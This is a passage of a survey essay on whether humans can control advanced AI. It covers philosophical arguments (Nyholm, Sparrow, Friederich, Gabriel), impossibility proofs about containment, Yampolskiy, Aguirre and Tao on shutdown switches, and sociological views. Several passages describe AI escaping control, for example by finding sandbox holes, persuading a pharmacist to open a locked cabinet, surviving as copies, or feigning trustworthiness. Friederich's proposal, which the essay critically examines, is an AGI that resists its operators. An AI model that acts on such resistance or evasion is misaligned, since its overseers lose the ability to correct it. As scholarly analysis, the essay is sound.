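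Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* raises a deeper problem for tracking. A superintelligence would have options that no human has thought of, and human concepts might fit those options badly or not at all. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans cannot conceive, so Conitzer reverses the roles and imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

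In the first scenario, the humans do what the ants want, building bridges for their colonies and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so they can't help when a disease arrives and the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom and are rewarded for killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies so that they can enjoy killing the anteaters.

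The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements. In the first, humans may study in their spare time. They identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but still take only the kinds of action they took before. In the second, humans may only inform the ants. They convey where the food is, but cannot explain infection. In the third, humans may act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but are not allowed to develop an antifungal.

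After that, the restrictions loosen. In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants that do not know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics and decides, after some controversy, that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

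An obvious objection to the comparison with ants is that people have language and can learn, over generations and with help from AI, what no individual could work out alone. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible, but replies that it helps only if nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding, and he cites quantum physics as a hint that some things may. The example is not very convincing, because people have used quantum physics successfully for decades without an intuitive picture of it. But his reply rightly implies that anyone who expects to guide a superintelligence by human reasons needs some argument that those reasons will still apply to its options.

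Conitzer suggests that present alignment research suits AI that is dangerous without being superintelligent, such as a system that outperforms people only in speed and scale. A supply agent somewhat cleverer than the chief pharmacist is in that class. He calls aligning a true superintelligence "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well might require solving every other problem in philosophy.

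### When control is a vice

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks when people should want control over AI. He objects that writers such as Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discuss control as though more of it were always better.

Control can be more or less direct. A driver controls a car directly through the steering wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by instructing a chauffeur. People can usually raise an arm at will but can influence their mood only indirectly, for example by listening to jazz. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in rain and when tired, while a novice keeps it only in good conditions.

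Nyholm also separates several aspects of control that usually go together in a simple tool: whether it follows a person's wishes, and whether that person can understand it, monitor it, intervene in what it does and stop it. In an organisation, different people may have these abilities, and perhaps nobody has all of them. In the hospital, for example, the engineers understand the agent and the director can stop it.

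More direct control is not always safer. In an example Nyholm borrows from Yampolskiy, a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop, and the car causes a pile-up because it obeys every order immediately.

Nyholm's main argument is that whether control over an AI system is good in itself depends on whether it resembles self-control or control over another person. People admire self-control for its own sake, and many philosophers count it as part of virtue or dignity. They regard control over another adult as wrong in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If a hospital's staff use a supply agent to pursue their own goals, the agent extends their agency, and keeping it in check is a form of organisational self-control. If the system is a person, or looks and behaves like one, then controlling it resembles mastery over a person, but failing to control it may be dangerous. Nyholm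 calls this the control dilemma.

He doubts that robots will ever be full moral persons, so he objects to complete control over a lifelike humanoid robot mainly because it would symbolize something deeply wrong, even if the robot felt nothing. He advises against building humanoid robots without a strong reason, and prefers AI that people can see as an extension of themselves.

An AGI would probably run in a data centre and have no face, but it could still resemble a person. Language models converse in the first person and often have names and personalities, and some users of companion chatbots have grieved when an update changed their chatbot. If symbols matter as much as Nyholm thinks, his advice applies to a chatbot's manner as well as to a robot's appearance. Still, a symbolic wrong matters little compared with a serious risk of catastrophe, and the argument is strong only if some AI systems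 can themselves be wronged.

In 2023, Vacek replied to Nyholm that "limited yet considerable control" over AI is desirable, according to the summary in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). Vacek argues that nobody sensible wants complete control, and that even a jealous partner who wants to choose the other's clothes and friends does not want to decide how often they blink. Someone who dictated exactly what an intelligent system does, when and how would lose the benefit of its intelligence. The 2026 paper itself treats control as the ability to set goals and reach them.

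Vacek then argues that control over other people is not wrong by default. Employers have considerable control over employees, teachers over pupils and heads of research projects over their teams, and they need it to do their jobs well. In each case the role limits the control. An employer, for example, may check an employee's work but may not interfere with their religion. Anyone who thinks controlling a humanoid robot is wrong must therefore explain why it resembles the jealous partner's control more than the employer's.

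One answer to that challenge is that employees agree to the job, get paid and can resign, while a developer designs an AI system for its role and never lets it leave. Vacek could reply that pupils and conscripted soldiers cannot leave either, but pupils are in school largely for their own good, and conscription eventually ends. The comparison with employment therefore justifies control over AGI only if the AGI has no interests that the role neglects.

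Considerable control may also be too little for safety. An employer can tolerate incomplete control because one bad employee can do limited damage and the police can deal with the worst cases. An AGI that obeyed its overseers in nearly everything might still do irreparable harm in the few cases where it disobeyed. Vacek leaves "considerable" largely undefined, and defining it is most of the difficulty when a system is more powerful than its controllers.

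### Would a friendly superintelligence leave people free?

If people cannot control a superintelligence, the usual fallback is to make it kind. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if it worked. He starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets.

The argument relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which people are unfree whenever someone dominates them. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of those affected, as they see them. A slave whose master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Sparrow argues that a superintelligence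 would have this power over everybody, so everybody would be unfree even if it treated them kindly.

He argues that even a friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would be like a benevolent dictator, who is still a dictator. A better design might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as civil servants do for a parliament. But nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that stopped listening, whereas citizens can check such a government and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

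Sparrow argues that people would remain at an AGI's mercy so long as it could harm them if it wanted to, even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, only a machine that *could not* turn against people would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and adds that permanently fixed motives would be dangerous if the makers got them slightly wrong.

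Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans could not do so with a superintelligence, and would have every reason to please it as dogs please their owners. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research altogether, instead of trying to make a superintelligence friendly.

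Luck (2024) gives the strongest reply in *Freedom, AI and God*, which is that every step of Sparrow's argument also applies to God. An omnipotent and perfectly good being could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove it from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist. Many people will find that conclusion absurd, but a committed republican could accept it.

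Luck's second argument, which does not depend on religious sympathies, compares two futures. In the first, humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a superintelligence that cannot act against humanity's interests, and decides to protect its luxury by destroying every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the second, the superintelligence can intervene, and does. The second future is better, even though the superintelligence dominates humanity. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons. Parents, too, have powers over their children that the children cannot control, and the children would be worse off without them.

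A defender of Sparrow could answer that the reader of this story knows the machine is right, while the people in it would know only that something far stronger had overruled them for reasons they rejected. They would see the same thing if the machine were wrong. Children also grow up, and Luck grants that the comparison with them is imperfect.

Luck shows that freedom from domination is not worth every sacrifice. Sparrow partly concedes this when he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. His argument is best read as identifying a very serious harm that estimates of the benefits of friendly AI usually leave out. It does not show that this harm always outweighs the benefits.

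Sparrow's and Nyholm's positions also conflict. Sparrow would be satisfied only by a machine whose makers had left it unable to want anything other than what they chose. If that machine were a person, its makers would control it more completely than any slave owner ever controlled a slave.

### Symbiosis in place of alignment

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, worries instead about the humans in charge of an obedient AGI. He uses "alignment" in a narrow sense common among alignment researchers, in which an aligned system always tries to do what its operators want. Such an AGI, he argues, would give its operators enormous power. They could use the AGI as a weapon, build a dictatorship that nobody could challenge, or eventually hand the AGI so much authority that they lost control of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a similar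 point about misuse.

Friederich develops the argument using Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which people face while they are learning to build AGI and which largely disappears if they succeed. The abuse of aligned AGI is a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1% chance that whoever controls the AGI will seize power permanently. The chance of this happening within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Because the risk accumulates in this way, good intentions among the first operators give little reassurance about the long term.

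He finds the familiar remedies inadequate. Rival AGIs might check one another, but their attacks, unlike a nuclear strike, could be covert and cross no clear line. A ban would be hard to define and would not bind developers abroad. A democracy could reserve AGI for elected leaders and limit what they may do with it, but an aligned AGI, like an army that puts the president's wishes above the law, would not resist a leader who ignored the limits.

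Friederich therefore proposes that democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should build systems that do not simply obey their operators. Such a system would have goals of its own, including respect for human rights and resistance to capture by any person or group. In the relationship he calls symbiosis, people would broadly satisfy the system's goals, and it would contribute to their welfare. He describes this as a social project lasting generations. One of his models for such a system is a constitutional court, which serves the public partly by refusing to take orders from the government of the day.

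A system able to resist a tyrant can also resist an engineer who has found a fault in it. Symbiosis therefore gives up much of the corrigibility that alignment researchers want. If the AGI's idea of human rights were slightly wrong, people might be unable to correct it. Sparrow would add that people would then live at the discretion of a court they could not dissolve.

A defender can reply that courts do answer to someone, because a large enough majority can amend the constitution. An AGI might likewise refuse orders from any single operator but accept changes that had gone through a broad and slow public process. This seems to be the most promising form of the idea, but it is an alternative to alignment only in the narrow sense, since the system would be aligned with a procedure instead of a person. Friederich concedes that people who use the word more broadly may say that symbiosis achieves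 alignment. But a slow process would be too late to correct urgent faults. Soon after writing the article, Friederich came to think that AGI development may have to slow down radically for the transition to go well.

### Whose values should the system follow?

The dispute over symbiosis is partly about whom an AGI should answer to. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, discusses this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He first distinguishes several things an aligned system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests, or moral values.

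Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests can differ even when an agent only manages a hospital storeroom. An agent that follows the instruction "never run out of morphine" literally might buy the whole region's supply, which the pharmacist did not intend. One that infers preferences from past orders will learn the staff's bad habits. One that serves the hospital's interests may neglect patients elsewhere.

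Gabriel argues that theorists should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and install it in machines. People disagree deeply about morality, and even someone who had the right answer would have to impose it on everyone else. Gabriel explores three ways to find such principles. The first is to build on principles that many moral traditions already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. The second is to work out what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or another method of social choice.

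A critic could say that such principles fail to decide the hard cases. If the hospital has ten doses and twelve patients who will die without one, human rights do not determine which two go without. A vote would, but its result depends on who may vote, and the patients of the foreign clinic that lost its insulin probably could not. Gabriel's defenders can answer that a fair procedure need not give everyone what they want. A patient who lost a lottery for the last dose would have less cause to complain than one who was denied it because the director preferred private patients.

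How far people can rely on this approach with a superintelligence depends on whether there are moral facts, a question that Conitzer raises and Gabriel tries to set aside. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and people could feel somewhat easier about leaving decisions to it. However, they might not like what it found. In one of Conitzer's examples, the right thing to do is to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with lizards.

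### Could controlling an AI system wrong it?

All these arguments are about the interests of humans. If some AI systems come to have moral status, meaning that how people treat them matters for the systems' own sake, then controlling them could harm them too.

The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. The usual defence, which Bales rejects, is that a well-designed system would not mind. An AGI that wanted only to keep a hospital stocked, for example, could do its work without frustrating any of its desires. Its contentment does not answer his objection, because the designer chose the desires that make it content, for the designer's own benefit.

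One may object that evolution and parents shape every child's first desires, and that a child who grows up to love medicine because both parents were doctors has suffered no wrong. But most people would be repelled by parents who arranged a child's whole character so that it would never want to do anything except work for them, even if the child was happy. Bales's conclusion seems right about that extreme case, but it is less clear for a system that merely finds helping people agreeable and can also care about other things.

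In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans, and they conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between keeping AI safe and treating it well. Used on a person, confinement would be imprisonment, honeypots would be a form of deception, interpretability tools would read private thoughts, and retraining would alter the person's character without consent.

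The main objection is that nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status, while an uncontrolled AGI could be extremely dangerous to humans, so it would be reckless to give up safety measures for the sake of beings that may feel nothing. This is a good reason to keep the measures, but not a good reason to ignore the harm they might do to AI systems. Similarly, societies quarantine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, but still owe them decent treatment and no more confinement than the danger requires.

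Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking first for measures that serve both aims. Some legal scholars think giving AI systems certain rights would be one, because the systems would then have less reason to fight their makers. A more modest example is to store a retired model instead of deleting it. This costs little, doesn't reduce anyone's power to switch the model off, and leaves open the possibility of making amends if the model turns out to have mattered morally.

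## Do impossibility proofs show that AGI cannot be controlled?

Some computer scientists go further than the philosophers and argue that no engineer, however clever, could control a superintelligence, because doing so would require a computation that is mathematically impossible. The best-known version of this argument, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), rests on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

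### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number never does. Other cases are much harder, such as a program that goes through the even numbers above two and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether it ever stops, one would have to settle a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742.

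The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

Turing showed that no such procedure exists. Suppose someone had written one, called Checker. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". If Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Checker predicts it will do, so Checker is wrong whichever prediction it makes.

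The argument shows that every possible Checker fails on some program, even a Checker written by a superintelligence. But we can still tell that some programs stop, such as the countdown from ten.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world. Containing it means stopping R whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

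To show that this procedure cannot exist, they take any program T with any input I and build a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can hurt nobody. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a routine that harms people. So HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and only then:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

Anyone with the Harm procedure could therefore use it to solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, the Harm procedure cannot exist.

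The proof is correct, but its central idea is old. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) traces that idea to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have it and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

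### Every program, or this one?

Therefore, no single procedure can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones without error. IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, made a stronger claim in its publicity, announcing that the team had shown "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI".

CSER replies that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

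One of the paper's examples shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had yet managed to analyse about 40 programs with only five internal states each. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

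Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that it can take at least one action that harms people. They argue that restricted programs would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

But a web browser also runs more or less arbitrary programs, since it runs whatever code a web page sends it. Browser makers keep this code away from the user's files by running it in a sandbox, rather than trying to predict what each program will do. The paper leaves out this kind of confinement because it assumes from the start that a harmful action is within the machine's reach. Sandboxes do have holes, and a superintelligence might find one or persuade somebody to make one. The theorem has no bearing on these problems, though they are serious.

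The paper also defines containment so that the controller must allow every harmless program to run. A more cautious controller could sort programs into "safe" and "not sure" and block everything in the second group. It would stop some harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best anyone can hope for is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all the errors could be harmless programs being blocked. A controller that blocked every program would be perfectly safe but useless. How much useful work a better one could allow is an open question that computability theory does not answer.

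The theorem is also not about intelligence, so it cannot show that AGI is harder to control than other software. Yuan (2021), reporting for the technology site Synced, says Alfonseca believes full control of AGI will be impossible too, because nobody can control a human being in all circumstances, but this argument is an analogy, not a proof.

### A program that anyone can check

Suppose the hospital replaces its supply agent with a much simpler controller. Each morning it reads how many vials of the sedative are in stock (0 to 500), how many intensive care used the day before (0 to 200), and whether there is a national shortage. It then uses a fixed table to look up how many vials to send. The hospital wants a guarantee that during a shortage intensive care will get at least 50 vials whenever 50 are in stock.

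The table has 501 × 201 × 2 = 201,402 entries, and a laptop can check them all in under a second. If they all pass, the guarantee holds for every day the controller runs, provided the readings are right and the hardware works. The same approach works for any program with a small, fixed amount of memory, because the checker can go through every state the program could reach.

Suppose an engineer adds an instruction to run any program a supplier sends and to cancel the ward's delivery if that program finishes. The hospital has then built HaltHarm, and no general method can determine which suppliers' programs are safe to accept.

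Language models are hard to prove safe because they have too many possible inputs to check and because harm has no precise definition, not because of the theorem. A model that reads at most 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, and writes a reply of limited length, always stops. Given a precise definition of a harmful reply, its safety is mathematically decidable. But it has 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible inputs of the full length alone, and nobody could check them one by one.

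CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice. It proposes designing them so that people can check them, for instance by not letting them run arbitrary subprograms. This would avoid the problem, but developers are moving away from such designs, since today's AI agents routinely write and run code.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2015 survey with Sotala, has made the broadest argument that advanced AI is uncontrollable. He belongs only partly to the alignment community. He quotes Yudkowsky and forum posts at length, but he works at a university, publishes in academic journals and draws on fields such as control theory. He also argues that alignment researchers' whole project rests on an unproven assumption.

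*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) notes that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and reports finding no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable. This is a fair complaint, although people built aeroplanes without first proving that flight was possible. Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's observation that an impossibility claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working design would refute it.

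Yampolskiy's example of the self-driving car told to stop, which Nyholm borrowed, illustrates four types of control:

- **Explicit control:** the car stops at once, wherever it is.
- **Implicit control:** it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- **Delegated control:** it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

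He argues that none of these can give people both complete safety and complete control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox, in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This shows only that nobody can carry out a contradictory order. A soldier given the same order would ask what the officer meant, and that would not show that the army had lost control of the soldier.

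Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that these improved people would not be us, so serving them would amount to replacing humanity. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, or its advice would be useless. That does not follow, since a doctor who shares a patient's wish to live can still give useful advice because the doctor knows more medicine.

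The implicit and aligned types, in his view, merely trade some safety for some control.

Yampolskiy then collects impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, a system is controllable if some signal can move it into any possible state, and observable if its outputs reveal its internal state. Some systems are neither. Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates, and Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a mind they cannot model. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, which has its own following in information science. Touchette and Lloyd showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can reduce the system's disorder by at most one additional bit. Finally, Yampolskiy points to philosophers' failure to agree on a moral code, and to people who would build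 malicious AI on purpose.

Most of the control-theory results show limits on *perfect* control, and safety usually requires much less. A zookeeper cannot put a tiger into any state at will and has only a poor model of its mind, but a good wall keeps the tiger in. Yampolskiy could answer that people know how high tigers jump, but nobody knows the limits of a superintelligence's abilities. This is a reasonable worry, but no theorem establishes it.

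Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on the claim that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 important decisions a day. If each carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 31%. If each carries a one-in-a-billion chance, it is about 3.6% even over a century. Neither system is completely safe, but anyone would have strong reason to prefer the second. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he describes an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control, and says that such a system could still be very beneficial. His paper is therefore a better argument for building less capable AI than for giving up on control.

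Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control even more strictly, as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Wiener's checkers programs would have failed that test in the 1950s because they beat their own programmers, even though anyone could switch them off.

Some theorems support the possibility of control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property called shutdown instructability and prove that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user. Their result means that control of this kind is logically possible, but it does not show that anyone can train an AGI to have the property.

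### The slow chief executive

Speed is a better reason than computability to doubt that AGI can be controlled. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of granting it to them. He also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but where philosophers mean tracking and tracing, he means that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

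His central analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. A year at the company feels like about a week to the executive, and nearly 17 days pass at the office while the executive sleeps for eight hours. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff then find ways to route decisions around the boss so that the company can get on with its work. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

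To illustrate the bottleneck with invented figures, suppose the company makes 1,000 important decisions in each of its days, and 50 of its days pass in one of the executive's. If the executive reviews one decision a minute for eight hours, they review 480 of the 50,000 decisions made that day, or just under 1%.

This can happen even if everyone at the company is loyal, so Aguirre thinks human control would be impossible or meaningless even with a perfectly aligned superintelligence. If the system were not aligned, people would also be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are.

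The executive could order the company to wait for approval. The company would then move at the executive's pace and lose most of its advantage, and a rival without such an order would overtake it. So the analogy depends on competition as much as on speed, and Aguirre lists competitive races and economic pressure to delegate among the obstacles. A rule binding all the rivals would weaken the argument considerably.

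Slow people can also govern fast systems by setting limits in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, so no official has to react as fast as the trading programs. This works because officials know what to watch for. But a superintelligence would find options that its overseers had not foreseen. If they used other fast AI systems to watch it, they would have to trust those systems.

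Aguirre does not claim that controlling superintelligence is strictly impossible. He accepts that people might achieve it by building formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care, but says this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. His proposal is close to CSER's, but he is much less hopeful that anyone will adopt it.

### A brake on chips and physical actions

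Yong Tao, a decision analyst, is far more optimistic. In *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, Tao (2025) points out that any AI, however intelligent, is software running on chips that people supply and power. It can open a valve only if somebody has connected the valve to a computer, and people can choose to leave out that connection or put an override on it. Tao wants the law to require shut-off switches for existential threats, limits on AI's access to resources, and ways for people to intervene in emergencies. He would keep control of the chips' power switches at least partly out of digital reach. He claims that these measures, together with legal constraints on AI decisions, would reduce the risks to "residual human errors".

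Part of this is right. Nobody can hack a hand-operated circuit breaker over a network, no matter how clever they are.

But AI systems can also act through people. In one of Tao's own examples, an AI approves a loan, the money moves electronically and the borrower buys equipment with it. The AI has changed the physical world without controlling any machinery. Tao admits that the number of users, their varied motives and AI's growing persuasive power make complete control extremely challenging. This admission is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

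Copies are a problem here, as they are for corrigible systems. By Tao's own account, an AI's life ends only when someone erases every copy, which one operator's switch cannot do. The operator may also be reluctant to use the switch. If a hospital has relied on an AI system for years and nobody remembers how to order supplies without it, switching it off could kill patients.

A shut-off switch also helps only if people know when to press it, a problem Wiener raised long ago. Physical limits that people set beforehand are more reliable. A cabinet that holds the sedatives and opens only with the pharmacist's key stays shut however fast the supply agent thinks. The agent could still persuade the pharmacist to open it, which under Tao's scheme would presumably be a residual human error.

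## What do sociologists say about controlling AGI?

Sociologists study the firms, courts, regulators and governments that would have to keep a powerful AI system within limits. Even a simple safeguard depends on people and how they are managed. A locked medicine cabinet, for example, keeps sedatives from an AI agent only as long as the people with the key are careful and their managers give them time to be. Sociologists have no common position on control. *A Sociological Eye on AI* (Solaroli and Garzonio, 2026) describes a vast and fragmented literature on generative AI, whose contributors often work in parallel without responding to one another. Volker Schmidt of the National University of Singapore is the most pessimistic about control.

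### Can anyone steer a whole society?

Schmidt's article "Taming AI with morals? Skeptical notes" appeared in the journal *Risk Sciences* in 2025. According to the publisher's summary (KeAi, *Taming AI with morals?*, 2025), Schmidt argues that if leading experts are right about the risks of AI, including human extinction, there is little reason to expect politics or ethics to contain them.

The argument rests on systems theory, which the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann developed. In Luhmann's account, a modern society consists of subsystems such as law, politics, science and the economy, with no centre, and each subsystem judges things by its own standard. Courts ask whether something is legal, scientists whether it is true, businesses whether it pays, and politicians whether it will help them win or keep office. Suppose researchers find that a new model is dangerous. Other scientists see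 a result to check, investors see a possible loss, and a minister sees a problem before the next election. Nobody oversees all of these groups and can turn their reactions into a plan. Schmidt thinks the state is fragmented in the same way.

This leads to doubts about regulation. Laws may be obsolete by the time they take effect. To work, they would need worldwide agreement and strong enforcement, which rival states are unlikely to provide. AI systems are also getting cheaper, and people can download some for free.

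The theory seems too strong, because societies with no centre have restrained dangerous technologies before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ralph Nader, in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, attacked the car industry's view that crashes were isolated cases of reckless driving. Cars became much safer afterwards. After fatal crashes, regulators grounded Boeing's entire 737 MAX-8 fleet for well over a year. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely succeeded.

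None of this required anyone to steer society as a whole. Even a car maker that doesn't care about passengers has reason to install seat belts if a recall would cost more. Luhmann's theory allows for this kind of influence, since it holds that subsystems constantly disturb one another, though none can command another. The theory gives good reason not to expect a master plan for AI, but little reason to rule out effective limits.

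Schmidt's specific points about AI are stronger. Few factories made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and a reactor needs materials that are hard to get. AI models are readily available by comparison, as *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) points out, so a failure can start almost anywhere. Training the most capable models still takes enormous data centres, which governments can find. But copying a finished model costs very little, so the authorities would have to act before its release, whereas with cars, aircraft and the ozone layer they acted after the damage was visible.

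Schmidt is no more hopeful about ethics, because moral norms differ between traditions, can justify opposite actions and lack reliable enforcement. Heavy moralising may also inflame conflicts instead of settling them. Professional ethics is a partial counterexample, because a surgeon who operates without consent can lose the licence to practise. Alignment researchers could add that training may build a norm into a model, so that the model follows it without any threat of punishment. They would still have to choose the norm, and Schmidt's point that moral traditions disagree applies to that choice.

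### Machines as members of society

Luhmann held that society consists of communications, not people. On that view, a language model that drafts contracts and answers customers already takes part in society, whatever goes on inside it.

Steve Woolgar's *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) raised a similar possibility much earlier. Woolgar examined how people discussed AI and the "expert systems" of the day, programs that applied specialists' knowledge. He found a strong rhetoric of progress, wide disagreement about what the machines could do, and a narrow idea of what sociologists were competent to study. He suggested using AI to reassess sociology's axiom that human behaviour is distinctively social.

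Lindgren and Holmström, in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, want researchers to treat human and technological actors as social actors "on equal terms". *A sociology without humans* (2026), in the journal *Current Sociology*, discusses AI as a threat to humanity. It argues that sociological reflection is necessary because AI is spreading across society and massive investment is going into systems with more and more agency.

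Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, long argued that nobody knows how to build a machine that can learn to belong to a society. He concluded that no computer would pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether the other party is human. He later acknowledged that this critique might be "becoming less secure". Language models have weakened it a great deal, since they pick up jokes, manners and professional jargon from text that people wrote for one another.

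The dispute matters for control because people repair a faulty tool, but hold a colleague to a role through instructions, supervision, reputation and the threat of dismissal. Developers can already give a model a role and a professional code. It is less clear that sanctions would work, because a bad reputation deters only someone with something to lose. A model may also have learned to act like a trustworthy colleague without being trustworthy.

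In *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, Xie uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, which is finding means to a given end, and value rationality, which is judging which ends are worth having. Xie argues that AI has only the first, so people could misuse it in ways that destroy humanity. The bottle factory is a pure case of instrumental rationality. Xie also argues that AI cannot replace humans because it is a small part of the wider technology of automation, but the size of a technical field doesn't limit what its products can do.

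### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory of accidents needs no assumption about what machines want. In 1979 a series of mechanical faults and human errors brought the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania close to catastrophe. Perrow, a sociologist, studied the event and could find no single cause. Several trivial faults had combined in a way that got past the safety equipment. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems make such accidents practically inevitable because of two properties:

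- **Interactive complexity:** parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see.
- **Tight coupling:** trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to stop it.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can usually teach a sick professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In some settings of this kind, a major accident becomes more likely over time whatever people do to increase safety, according to *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on the US patient-safety site PSNet.

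Part of the reason is that the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so engineers can test every part thoroughly and still encounter a combination that nobody tried. A system with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three. One with 200 parts has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

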